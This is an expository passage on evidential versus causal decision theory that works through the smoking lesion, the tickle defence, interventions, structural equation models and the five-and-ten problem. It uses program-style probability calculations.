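Di Lavore and Román therefore start instead from a Markov category, which has conditionals but no observations, and add a new symbol for the observation of each constant. The symbol has no probability attached, and its main rule is that after observing that a wire carries 23, one may replace the wire with the constant 23. They prove that one can rewrite any program with such exact observations as an observation followed by an ordinary process, and that this process is the program's normalisation. For instance, the thermometer program becomes "draw a reading and observe that it is 23, then draw a temperature from the conditional for 23". The second half is the normal distribution with mean 22.4, and no step divides by zero.

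In *Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and colleagues add a proof that different ordinary processes remain different after the new symbols are introduced. They also compare their construction with Cond, which Dario Stein and Sam Staton published in 2021. Cond treats two programs as the same if they are observationally equivalent, which roughly means that no larger program containing them could reveal a difference. The newer construction treats fewer programs as the same and does not need Cond's assumption about the supports of distributions.

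Exact observations compare a variable with a constant, and they do not define what it means to observe that two continuous variables are equal. Let X and Y be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One could express their equality as X − Y = 0 or as Y / X = 1, but the average of X² is 0.5 after observing the first and 1 after observing the second. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. EDT can avoid it in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent chooses any real number and a predictor has to guess it exactly. Once the agent's choice is fixed at x, the guess only has to equal the constant x, and both ways of writing the constraint give the same V(x).

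### What the framework leaves out

The algebra has no recursion, so a program cannot call itself, and it has no higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs. A program therefore cannot pass the agent's decision procedure to a predictor to run. It has to represent the procedure with a label such as "one-boxer" and specify separately what agents with that label do. Di Lavore and Román expect that known extensions of monoidal categories could add recursion and higher-order functions.

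The algebra also does not determine what an agent should observe. The 2024 paper illustrates this with the Sailor's Child problem, a relative of the Sleeping Beauty problem in philosophy. A sailor visits one woman in port A and another in port B, and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he has a child in each port. If it lands heads, he has one child, in the port that comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child in port A and want to know the probability that you are his only child. If the program observes that port A has a child, heads keeps a weight of 1/4 and tails 1/2, so the answer is 1/3. Without this observation, the answer is 1/2. Di Lavore and colleagues treat the child's existence like any other observation and answer 1/3. That seems reasonable, but philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence is evidence of this kind, and the program includes the observation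 only because its authors had already decided that it is.

The framework also contains no argument for EDT. Di Lavore and Román take the rule as given, and report that it does better than CDT in some problems and worse in others. They do not formalise CDT, but suggest that the same diagrams could represent its interventions.

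## The smoking lesion and the difference between observing and setting an action

The smoking lesion has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with a gene in place of the predictor. The gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than other people only because more of them carry the gene. An agent who does not know whether she has the gene would enjoy smoking a little and would hate to get cancer. Should she smoke?

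In reality, smoking causes lung cancer, although the statistician Ronald Fisher once suggested that a common cause might explain the correlation. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern calls the imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer "Big Tobacco's Dream".

Smoking is better than abstaining whether or not the agent gets cancer, so the dominance argument for taking both boxes applies here too, and CDT recommends smoking. A simple application of EDT recommends abstaining. Sjölander describes the smoking lesion as less controversial than Newcomb's problem, and some defenders of EDT accept that the agent should smoke. They argue that EDT also recommends smoking once it takes into account what the agent knows about herself.

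### Observing the action

Suppose half of all people have the gene. Among people with the gene, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Among people without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. The agent assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −1000 to cancer.

| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gene ← UNIFORM{yes, no} | 0.5 (yes) + 0.5 (no) |
| 2 | action ← CASE gene OF yes ↦ 0.8 smoke + 0.2 abstain; no ↦ 0.2 smoke + 0.8 abstain | 0.40 (yes, smoke) + 0.10 (yes, abstain) + 0.10 (no, smoke) + 0.40 (no, abstain) |
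| 3 | OBSERVE(action = smoke) | 0.40 (yes, smoke) + 0.10 (no, smoke) |
| 4 | health ← CASE gene OF yes ↦ 0.5 cancer + 0.5 well; no ↦ 0.1 cancer + 0.9 well | 0.20 (yes, smoke, cancer) + 0.20 (yes, smoke, well) + 0.01 (no, smoke, cancer) + 0.09 (no, smoke, well) |
| 5 | utility ← CASE (action, health) OF (smoke, cancer) ↦ −999; (smoke, well) ↦ 1; (abstain, cancer) ↦ −1000; (abstain, well) ↦ 0 | the same four combinations, each with its utility |
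| 6 | RETURN(utility) | 0.21 (−999) + 0.29 (1) |

The validity is 0.5, so the probability of cancer is 0.42 and the mean utility is −419. If line 3 observes "abstain" instead, the program returns 0.09 (−1000) + 0.41 (0), which gives a 0.18 probability of cancer and a mean utility of −180. EDT therefore recommends abstaining, since its mean utility is higher by 239.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory, models the smoking lesion by renaming the variables in its evidential and causal models of Newcomb's problem. According to the paper, an agent that follows EDT refrains from smoking for the same reason that it takes one box.

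### Setting the action

An intervention is an edit to the program. It removes line 2, which links the gene to the action, and the observation in line 3, and puts a constant in their place:

```
gene ← UNIFORM{yes, no}
action ← smoke
health ← CASE gene OF
    yes ↦ 0.5 cancer + 0.5 well
    no  ↦ 0.1 cancer + 0.9 well
```

The last two lines are unchanged. The program discards no runs, so the validity is 1 and the probability of the gene stays at 0.5. The probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, whichever constant the second line contains.

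| | Probability of the gene | Probability of cancer | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe smoking | 0.8 | 0.42 | −419 |
| Observe abstaining | 0.2 | 0.18 | −180 |
| Set the action to smoking | 0.5 | 0.30 | −299 |
| Set the action to abstaining | 0.5 | 0.30 | −300 |

CDT uses the last two rows and recommends smoking by a margin of 1. More generally, Hausman (2010) writes in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* that conditioning takes a probability distribution as given, while intervening changes it.

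As in the program that drew Newcomb's prediction from the choice, the order of the draws affects the result of setting an action but not the result of observing it. If the smoking program drew the action first, with even odds, the gene would then have a probability of 0.8 after smoking and 0.2 after abstaining. Observing the action would still give −419 and −180, but setting it would give those values too. To get −299 and −300, the programmer has to know that the gene influences the action and not the reverse.

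### The tickle defence

The program does not describe how the gene makes people smoke. Presumably it gives them a desire for cigarettes, and the agent can notice a desire before she acts on it. Philosophers call this desire a tickle. The tickle defence is the argument that it reconciles EDT with smoking. The best-known advocate of this defence is Ellery Eells, who developed it in the early 1980s.

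The program below adds the desire. The gene affects the action only through the desire, and the agent has a 1% chance of acting against it, so both actions remain possible.

```
gene ← UNIFORM{yes, no}
desire ← CASE gene OF
    yes ↦ 0.8 present + 0.2 absent
    no  ↦ 0.2 present + 0.8 absent
action ← CASE desire OF
    present ↦ 0.99 smoke + 0.01 abstain
    absent  ↦ 0.01 smoke + 0.99 abstain
OBSERVE(desire = present)
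OBSERVE(action = smoke)
```

The remaining lines are the same as before. Once the program observes the desire, the gene has probability 0.8, and observing the action does not change this. The probability of cancer is 0.42 for both actions, so smoking is worth −419 and abstaining −420. If the agent observes that she has no desire to smoke, the probability of cancer is 0.18 for both actions, so smoking is worth −179 and abstaining −180. EDT recommends smoking in both cases.

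The desire to smoke is evidence that the agent has the gene, but the agent already has this evidence, and abstaining cannot remove it. In statistical terms, the desire screens off the action from the gene. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains this with a causal diagram. The gene is a confounder, a common cause that creates a correlation between smoking and cancer. Observing the gene would remove the correlation, and so does observing anything on the only path from the gene to smoking, such as the desire.

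The defence works only if all of the gene's influence passes through something the agent can observe. Eells argued that for a rational agent it always does. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), he assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act in a certain way only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the action seem best. An agent who knows all her own beliefs and desires therefore has the information she needs, whether or not she feels anything like a craving. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle. Jeffrey had a similar view, on which an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities she has at the end of deliberation, and she then learns nothing more from the action itself. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that on both views, the agent's ability to anticipate her own choice removes the evidence the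 action would otherwise provide. The same reasoning leads such an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Imperfect self-knowledge

If the agent cannot observe her desire, we remove the program's first OBSERVE statement. Smoking is then worth about −417 and abstaining −182, so EDT again recommends abstaining. According to Neal, an agent who can sense whether she has a tickle is not in a real smoking lesion case, so her case cannot show which theory is right. On this view, the tickle defence addresses a different problem from the hard case, in which introspection does not help.

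EDT may still recommend abstaining when the agent is nearly certain of her own desires. Suppose introspection leaves her 99% sure she has the desire to smoke. In the program above, 99% of people with the desire smoke, compared with 1% of people without it. If she abstains, her probability of having the desire falls from 0.99 to 0.5, so abstaining is worth −300, while smoking is still worth about −419. She would have to be more than about 99.996% sure of her desire before EDT recommended smoking. The threshold is this high because cancer matters a thousand times as much as smoking and her action is strong evidence about her desire.

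David Lewis, who defended CDT, made this objection without the numbers. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind cannot face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Such an agent may not know how strong her desires are before she acts, or something other than her beliefs and desires may influence what she does. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best version of each theory, applied by agents who are able to follow it. CDT is also demanding, since its followers must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. Huttegger's reply is fair if the question is which theory describes ideal choice, but it is less helpful to an agent who is 99% sure of her desires and wants to know whether to smoke.

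The defence also fails if the gene affects the action other than through the desire. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern gives the example of a predictor who considers both whether someone feels inclined to take one box and whether she will follow through. In the smoking program, suppose that people with the desire smoke with probability 0.99 if they have the gene and 0.95 if they don't. An agent who observes her desire with certainty then has a 0.81 probability of having the gene if she smokes and 0.44 if she abstains. Smoking is worth about −422 and abstaining −278, so a difference of four percentage points in how often people act on the desire is enough to reverse EDT's recommendation from smoking to abstaining.

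Neal considers whether such an influence might arise because the lesion affects which decision theory a person follows, so that people who have it tend to follow CDT and therefore smoke. He quotes a reply that this is absurd, because the two theories differ about smoking only for people who know they face this problem, while the lesion is supposed to cause smoking among people in general, most of whom have never heard of the problem. The reply seems right about the lesion, but it has less force in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may examine exactly how a person reasons about boxes.

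### Skyrms's objection

Even an agent with perfect access to her own mind has to get from her initial beliefs to the settled state that Eells and Jeffrey describe, and Skyrms argued in the 1980s that she may never reach it. Huttegger sets out the argument for Newcomb's problem, and it works the same way for the smoking lesion.

Let p be the agent's current probability that she will smoke. Skyrms assumes that p rises when smoking has the higher conditional expected utility, falls when abstaining does, and stops changing when the two are equal. He also assumes that the difference between the probability of cancer given smoking and the probability given abstaining shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain what she will do, because by then she already has nearly all the evidence her action could provide.

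Suppose that the gap is 0.96 × p × (1 − p). At p = 0.5 it is 0.24, as in the original program, and EDT favours abstaining. As the agent becomes more confident that she will abstain, p, her probability of smoking, falls and the gap shrinks. Smoking is worth 1 and cancer −1000, so the two actions are equally good when the gap is 0.001, which happens when p is about 0.001. If p were any lower, smoking would be better and p would rise again. She therefore settles at this point, almost sure that she will abstain but, in Skyrms's words about the corresponding one-boxer, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain that she will smoke only if she starts out more than about 99.9% sure of it.

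An agent stuck in this way regards both actions as equally good, but under CDT abstaining is a mistake. Eells replied that a real agent also feels some urgency to decide, which pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that how much someone dislikes delay is not part of EDT, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. He also objects that it is unclear why urgency should push her towards the choice that is correct under CDT rather than the other one.

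Huttegger's repair drops Skyrms's second assumption, so deliberation need not end in certainty about what one will do. It requires the agent to keep learning about her inclinations as long as her action still carries information, even while the two actions are tied. In the smoking example, she keeps reflecting when the gap reaches 0.001. The gap shrinks a little more, smoking becomes the better action, and p starts to rise. Huttegger shows that in Newcomb's problem every starting point then leads to taking both boxes, although the agent may lean towards one box for a while. The gap does not have to disappear, as long as it becomes small enough for the agent's inclination to reverse. Huttegger also shows that a slight push towards independence is enough to move the agent away from Skyrms's resting point.

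The repair depends on reflection continuing to close the gap, and Huttegger admits that it sometimes will not. Deliberation can cycle, or the agent may believe that a predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she cannot discover by thinking. Huttegger says an agent in this position lacks integrity, meaning that she does not believe her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. EDT and CDT can still disagree about what she should do, so the agreement that Eells and Jeffrey hoped for is limited to agents who expect to be in full control of their choices. This excludes the agents in the examples with the 99% introspection and the second route from gene to action.

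### A case with no confounder to observe

According to Vassend, Eells's metatickle and Jeffrey's ratifiability both make EDT imitate CDT by conditioning on whatever confounds the correlation between action and outcome. Vassend offers a problem in which such conditioning does not help because nothing confounds the correlation.

Your computer works well most of the time but occasionally freezes. You know nothing about computers, and no repair shop is nearby. It seems obvious that you should leave the computer alone, for two reasons:

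- Leaving it alone will not change the probability that it works.
- Trying to fix it will lower that probability.

Vassend proves that the two claims cannot both be true if "change" and "lower" refer to conditional probabilities within a single distribution. Like a desirability in Jeffrey's theory, the unconditional probability that the computer works is a weighted average over the actions. If one action leaves this probability unchanged and every other action lowers it, the weighted average must be less than the unconditional probability, which is a contradiction unless the other actions have probability zero. The proof assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to the agent's actions would be consistent with her other beliefs, not that she actually has such probabilities.

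Suppose a machine works exactly when a switch matches a hidden condition. The condition is equally likely to be in either of two states, and the switch normally matches it with probability 0.9. Forcing the switch into one position breaks its link with the condition and lowers the probability of success to 0.5. In CDT, leaving the machine alone means making no edit to the program, so the probability stays at 0.9. In EDT, if the agent assigns probability 1/3 to leaving the machine alone and 1/3 to each way of forcing the switch, her overall probability of success is about 0.63, and learning that she will leave the machine alone raises it to 0.9.

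EDT still recommends leaving the machine alone, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5. Vassend accepts that an evidential decision theorist can replace the first claim with the claim that doing nothing raises the probability of success, but argues that this has a drawback. If your computer has frozen about once every three weeks, you would naturally put the probability that it works next week at 2/3. In EDT you cannot assign that probability without first considering whether you are going to tamper with the computer.

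This drawback seems minor. The computer's record comes from weeks in which nobody tampered with it, so 2/3 is most naturally read as the probability that it works given that you leave it alone. Vassend makes a better point in reply to people who say that it doesn't matter to EDT where conditional probabilities come from. If that were so, an evidential decision theorist could declare that the probability of cancer given smoking is 0.30, the figure that results from an intervention, and no disagreement with CDT would remain. Defenders of EDT therefore have to say which conditional probabilities the evidence supports, without relying on a causal model for the answer.

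### Conditioning on an intervention

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, propose a different way to reconcile the theories. In their view, causal and evidential decision theorists can use the same formula and disagree only about what to put into it. One can condition on an event, such as smoking, or on an action that brings the event about. The smoking program can represent both if it has a further variable:

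```
intervention ← 0.98 none + 0.01 smoke + 0.01 abstain
action ← CASE (intervention, gene) OF
    (none, yes)    ↦ 0.8 smoke + 0.2 abstain
    (none, no)     ↦ 0.2 smoke + 0.8 abstain
    (smoke, any)   ↦ smoke
    (abstain, any) ↦ abstain
```

The program draws the intervention independently of the gene, so OBSERVE(intervention = smoke) leaves the gene's probability at 0.5 and gives a mean of −299. Observing an intervention to abstain gives −300. An ordinary OBSERVE statement has the same effect as the edit, so CDT can be expressed as EDT applied to a different variable. The general principle is the Causal Markov Condition, which implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or a common effect of both has already been observed.

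Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that suitable interventions may not exist. If an agent's dispositions fully determine what she does, nothing serves as the extra variable, yet she still has a choice to make. Robots are an example, and decision theory should apply to them. Where such a variable does exist, it may be unrelated to the agent's will. Random electrical fluctuations in her muscles could make her smoke regardless of her genes. They would technically count as interventions, but it would be odd for her to evaluate smoking by supposing that her arm twitched.

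There is also a problem with the arithmetic if the agent is unsure of the objective probabilities. Schwarz credits this objection to a 2017 paper by Stern. Suppose that the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. According to one, the chance of an intervention to smoke and the chance of cancer are both 0.9, and according to the other, both are 0.1. Under each hypothesis the intervention and cancer are independent. But if the agent learns that she has intervened to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and her probability of cancer becomes

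0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she learns that she has intervened to abstain, her probability of cancer is 0.18. With the utilities used above, smoking is worth −819 and abstaining −180, so she abstains even though she is certain that her intervention has no connection with cancer. Stern makes the same point with two weather forecasters who disagree about both rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. Seeing rain in New Orleans should make you trust the more pessimistic forecaster, and so expect worse air in Shanghai, even if you are sure that the rain and the air quality don't affect each other.

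One solution is to calculate the expected utility under each hypothesis and then average the results using the agent's present credences, which her action cannot change. This gives −499 for smoking and −500 for abstaining. Schwarz points out that this method makes interventions unnecessary. We can treat "she has the gene" and "she does not" as two hypotheses and condition on ordinary smoking within each. Smoking is worth −499 with the gene and −99 without it, and abstaining is worth −500 and −100. Averaging with weights of 0.5 gives −299 and −300 again. Lewis and Skyrms proposed essentially this version of CDT in the early 1980s. It also shows that CDT differs from EDT in how it averages, not only in what it conditions on.

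Stern, who once thought the objection was fatal, now argues that one can rescue Glymour and Meek's proposal by adding a condition on what counts as a genuine choice. The problem in the example arises because the agent's chance of intervening differs between the two hypotheses. If a choice is genuine only when every option has the same objective chance, the chance of an intervention to smoke must be 0.5 under both hypotheses. The intervention is then not evidence for either hypothesis, and the probability of cancer is 0.5 for both actions. A weaker condition, that the agent must be certain of the chances of her options, would also be enough here.

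The stronger condition is useful when the agent already has evidence about the effects of her choice. In Stern's example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could cause this, and the condition is much worse for the baby. A program would represent the oracle's news as an OBSERVE statement about the baby's weight, placed after the action. Given that observation, even an intervention to smoke is evidence that the baby does not have the condition, so the woman has a reason to take up smoking although it cannot change the baby's genes. When an action does not affect what was observed, switching to interventions removes any connection the observation creates between the action and an outcome. Here the connection remains because the weight is an effect of the intervention. If genuine choices require equal chances, evidence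 of this kind can show that the woman has no genuine choice, and Stern holds that the norms of rational choice do not apply to her in that situation. She should consider only the possibility that the low weight has some other cause.

Stern does not claim to have shown that choices are like this. The condition excludes many decisions, including that of a habitual smoker who is more likely to light up than not. Under it, an agent facing a good predictor should also be confident that she is not making a genuine choice. So evidential and causal decision theorists would still disagree under this proposal, but about what it takes to make a choice rather than which expected utility to maximise.

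Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, reconciles evidential and causal decision theory from the other direction, by adjusting causation to fit the evidence that guides an agent's choice. Price thinks that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses, and that this is part of what we mean by "cause". Price sides with causal decision theorists in realistic cases and with one-boxers in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, where Price considers causation itself strange.

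### Structural equations

Schwarz's and Stern's objections concern the difference between what an agent believes about the probabilities and what they really are. Sjölander, a statistician, argues in a paper of June 2026 that decision theorists often fail to keep the two apart, and proposes to do so with structural equation models. In such a model, an equation determines each variable from its causes and a random error term. For the smoking lesion, with G for the gene, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility, the equations are

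G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U).

The sign := shows that causation runs from right to left. The error terms are independent of one another and stand for everything else that affects each variable. The second equation corresponds to line 2 of the program. An intervention deletes this equation and replaces A with a constant in the others. Sjölander writes U(a) for the resulting utility. Including A in the equation for cancer allows for the possibility that smoking harms some people.

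An agent in this framework is a set of values for the error terms, and a population is a distribution over such sets. Sjölander adds variables for the decision theory D that an agent follows and the agent's model M of the population. An agent who follows EDT chooses the action a with the highest E(U | A = a; M), the average utility that her model predicts for people who take that action. An agent who follows CDT chooses the action with the highest E(U(a); M), the average utility that her model predicts if everyone were made to take it. Either agent's model may be wrong about the actual population.

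If D and M do not depend on the gene, the gene cannot affect what anyone who follows EDT or CDT does, because their theory and model determine their choices. The gene can therefore produce a correlation with smoking only through people who follow neither theory. This reasoning is close to the tickle defence, since an agent who knows that she follows EDT has reason to doubt that the statistics for the general population apply to her. But Sjölander's definition of EDT uses averages for the whole population and does not account for such private knowledge, so the EDT agents in the model abstain from smoking.

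Sjölander's test of which theory a policymaker should teach applies to the smoking program. If everyone follows EDT based on the existing statistics, everyone abstains. The average is then −300, rather than the −180 expected from those statistics, because half of the population still has the gene. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and the average is −299. Smokers in the original population are much worse off than abstainers, but persuading people to abstain only deprives them of a harmless pleasure.

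Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT under two assumptions. The agents' models must be correct about the quantities that their theory uses, and the decision theory must affect utility only through the action. Under the same assumptions, a third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. An agent who follows it maximises her own expected utility under an intervention, E(U(a, ε) | ε; M), where ε stands for her own error terms, instead of the population average. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, and that the better result has utility 1 and the worse one 0. Followers of CDT with correct models would all smoke, for an average of 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory would each choose the option that is better for them, for an average of 1.

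The optimality result is less surprising than it sounds, because a correct model in personal decision theory specifies exactly what utility each action would bring the agent, including whether she would get cancer. An agent with such a model has no uncertainty left and does best by picking the action with the higher utility. Sjölander also observes that the difference between observing and setting an action disappears at this level, since the agent gets the same utility from an action whether she chose it or someone imposed it. The theorem does not show how well an agent with only partial knowledge of herself would do, and both theories were designed for such agents.

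The assumption that a decision theory affects utility only through the action holds for the smoking lesion but can fail in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may detect which theory the agent follows. Sjölander's comparison can therefore favour EDT in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* separates the two problems in a similar way, by what depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The prediction depends on it and the cancer does not, so the paper recommends taking one box and smoking.

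## Actions the agent is certain not to take

If an agent is certain that it will not take action a, conditioning on a rejects every run of the program, and V(a) becomes zero divided by zero. An agent can have good reason for this certainty, for example if it knows that it always takes the better of two options and can see which one is better. But EDT has to compare the two options before it can recommend either, and it can't do that when the value of one is undefined.

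### An observation with zero validity

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and is certain it will take the $10. The program below conditions on the agent taking the $5.

| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | action ← 1 ten + 0 five | 1 (ten) |
| 2 | money ← CASE action OF ten ↦ 10; five ↦ 5 | 1 (ten, 10) |
| 3 | OBSERVE(action = five) | empty |
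| 4 | RETURN(money) | empty |

Every weight and the validity are zero after line 3. Line 2 gives the value of the $5 bill, but no run reaches that part of the line.

The result depends on how one defines the last step. Di Lavore and colleagues define an operation called rescaling, which normally returns the validity and the conditional distribution. For an empty subdistribution, it returns only a special symbol, so there is no distribution from which to compute a mean.

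Their definition of normalisation is more permissive. A normalisation n of a subdistribution f with validity v must satisfy

f(y) = v × n(y),

and its total weight must be 1 or 0. If v is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × n(y), which is true for every n. "$5 for certain" is therefore a correct normalisation of the program above, and so is "$1,000,000 for certain". Di Lavore and colleagues set n to zero everywhere in this case, but note that the answer is not unique.

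The Haskell code of Di Lavore and Román divides each weight by the total without checking whether the total is zero. When the total is zero, the program stops with an error, because Haskell's exact fractions do not allow division by zero. Since `argmax` has to compare the means of all the actions, it does not return "ten", even though V(ten) = 10 is well defined.

Counting a missing mean as 0 would be harmless for this agent, but it can make a recommendation depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which should never affect it. Suppose instead that the agent is certain it will take the $5. Then V(five) = 5 and V(ten) = 0, so it takes the $5. If we subtract 20 from both utilities, V(five) is −15 and V(ten) is still 0, so it takes the $10.

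Jeffrey's theory does not supply the missing value. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* restricts Jeffrey's formula for desirability to propositions with a probability above zero. The averaging axiom gives

des(five or ten) = [0 × des(five) + 1 × 10] / 1 = 10,

whatever des(five) may be.

### The five-and-ten problem

This choice of bills is a standard example in agent foundations, a field that studies how agents reason and choose when they are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it to show how an agent's knowledge of its own behaviour can interfere with its reasoning about alternatives. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code faces this problem immediately, because probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what the code will output.

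The main example is an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent gets whichever bill it takes. Given enough time, it always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

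Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, since it knows its own code and that of the environment.
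4. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", then one can prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They also consider an agent that searches for a proof of what both actions lead to, shortest first, and takes the better action. The non-spurious proof is very short in this simple environment, so the agent takes the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer in an equivalent environment that is harder to analyse. The agent will find a spurious proof first in that environment.

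The argument depends on the logical "if", which EDT does not use. A conditional probability with an impossible condition is undefined, not automatically 1. But an EDT agent can get stuck in a similar way if it uses some value in place of the undefined one. Suppose it is certain it will take the $5, and its reasoning produces an arbitrary value for V(ten). If this value is below 5, the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would. It never takes the $10, so it never gets evidence that the value was wrong.

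People often have absurd expectations about options they will not take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does her no harm, because she still takes the better bill. Such an error matters only when it concerns an option better than the one the agent expects to take.

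### When the action prior cancels

V(a) is well defined as long as the action a has a positive probability, however small. How the program draws the action determines whether V(a) stays the same when that probability changes.

Let π(a) be the action prior, and let k(o | a) be the weight that the rest of the program gives to outcome o once the action is a, allowing for any runs it discards. If k does not depend on π, observing the action leaves weight π(a) × k(o | a) on each outcome, so

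V(a) = Σ π(a) k(o | a) U(o) / Σ π(a) k(o | a) = Σ k(o | a) U(o) / Σ k(o | a).

The prior cancels if it is not zero, so studying would still be worth 6 to the student even if she thought the probability that she would study was one in a billion.

Now let the action depend on a hidden state h, such as a gene. If p(h) is the probability of the state, π(a | h) the probability of the action in that state, and u(a, h) the mean utility given both, then

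V(a) = Σ p(h) π(a | h) u(a, h) / Σ p(h) π(a | h),

where the sums run over h. Multiplying π(a | h) by the same number in every state makes no difference, but changing it in only one state does. V(a) therefore depends on how much more often the agent takes the action in some states than in others.

In a version of the smoking lesion problem with the same figures for the gene, cancer and the utilities as before, the agent smokes only in rare lapses, with an overall probability of one in a million. If g is the probability that she has the gene given that she smokes, then V(smoke) = −99 − 400g. Abstaining gives her almost no evidence about whether she has the gene, so V(abstain) is about −300 whatever causes her lapses.

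| Who lapses | P(gene given smoking) | V(smoke) | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only carriers | 1 | −499 | Abstaining |
| Carriers four times as often | 0.8 | −419 | Abstaining |
| Both equally often | 0.5 | −299 | Smoking |
| Non-carriers four times as often | 0.2 | −179 | Smoking |
| Only non-carriers | 0 | −99 | Smoking |

The table would look the same if she lapsed once in a billion times. EDT recommends abstaining if carriers lapse at least about 1% more often than non-carriers. At a lapse rate of exactly zero, the value is undefined, and its limit can be anything between −499 and −99, depending on how the rate approaches zero. An agent is unlikely to know how often carriers lapse relative to non-carriers when lapses almost never happen. This helps explain why *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that conditional estimates may be nonsensical for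 actions the agent almost certainly does not take.

### The dispute over act probabilities

So far, the agent has assigned probabilities to its own actions. Levi, who objected to such probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, denies that an agent can do this while it is still deciding, and some other philosophers agree. His slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues against this view and sorts the arguments for it by theme into agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory.

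In the betting argument, an agent's probability for an event is the highest price it would pay for a ticket that wins if the event happens, divided by the prize. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill is offered a ticket that pays $20 if it takes the $5. With the ticket, taking the $5 brings in $25 instead of the $10 it would otherwise collect, so the ticket is worth buying at any price below $15, or 0.75 of the prize. The limit is $95, or 0.95 of the prize, if the ticket pays $100, and zero if it pays $4. These figures can't be the agent's confidence that it will take the $5, because they depend on how much the ticket pays it to do so.

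Wolfgang Spohn added in 1977 that an agent's probabilities for its own acts are irrelevant to its decision. The agent should choose the act it values most, however probable that act is. The cancellation of the action prior supports this claim, and even in the smoking lesion problem the overall probability of smoking cancels out.

Levi's argument from vacuity bears most directly on the problem of zero validity. Suppose the agent is sure it will choose rationally and has worked out that taking the $10 is the only rational choice. It is then certain that it will not take the $5. But Levi holds that an option must be something the agent might do, as far as it knows. Taking the $5 is therefore no longer an option, and the advice to take the best available option is empty because only one remains. Levi concludes that an agent must not predict its choice while making it.

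Joyce and Rabinowicz take the opposite side. One reply to the betting argument is that the ticket changes what the agent is going to do. This makes bets a poor measure of the agent's confidence, but does not show that the agent has none. A probability also does not have to be useful in a decision to exist. For example, someone still choosing between two parties may need to estimate how likely she is to go to each when a friend asks where to meet her.

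The best answer to the vacuity argument distinguishes what an agent will not do from what it cannot do. The agent is certain it will take the $10 because it prefers the $10, and it would take the $5 if it preferred that. On Joyce's view, an agent's beliefs about what it will do come partly from its deliberation, so they do not restrict its choice as a locked door would.

Hájek argues that giving up act probabilities would also cause serious problems. If people lack them whenever they deliberate, their probabilities often have gaps, and these gaps threaten the ratio formula for conditional probability, the usual rule for learning from evidence, and the definition of independence. For example, a woman deciding whether to smoke could not have probabilities for both "I have the gene and smoke" and "I do not have the gene and smoke", because these would add up to a probability of smoking. EDT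 needs the probability that she has the gene given that she smokes, but she could not use the ratio formula to calculate it.

Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks Hájek successfully attacks some bad arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the view. Vavova introduces this version as the claim that a deliberating agent should not consider evidence about what it is likely to do. An agent could follow this rule and still have probabilities for its acts.

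Liu and Price argue in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2018) that much of the dispute over whether deliberation crowds out prediction is about words, or about which model of belief one adopts. In a related paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), they show that deliberation does crowd out prediction if betting behaviour defines probability, as it did for Frank Ramsey, but that one can easily extend Ramsey's model so that this no longer holds. They trace Joyce's rejection of the crowding-out claim to choices about how to use words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

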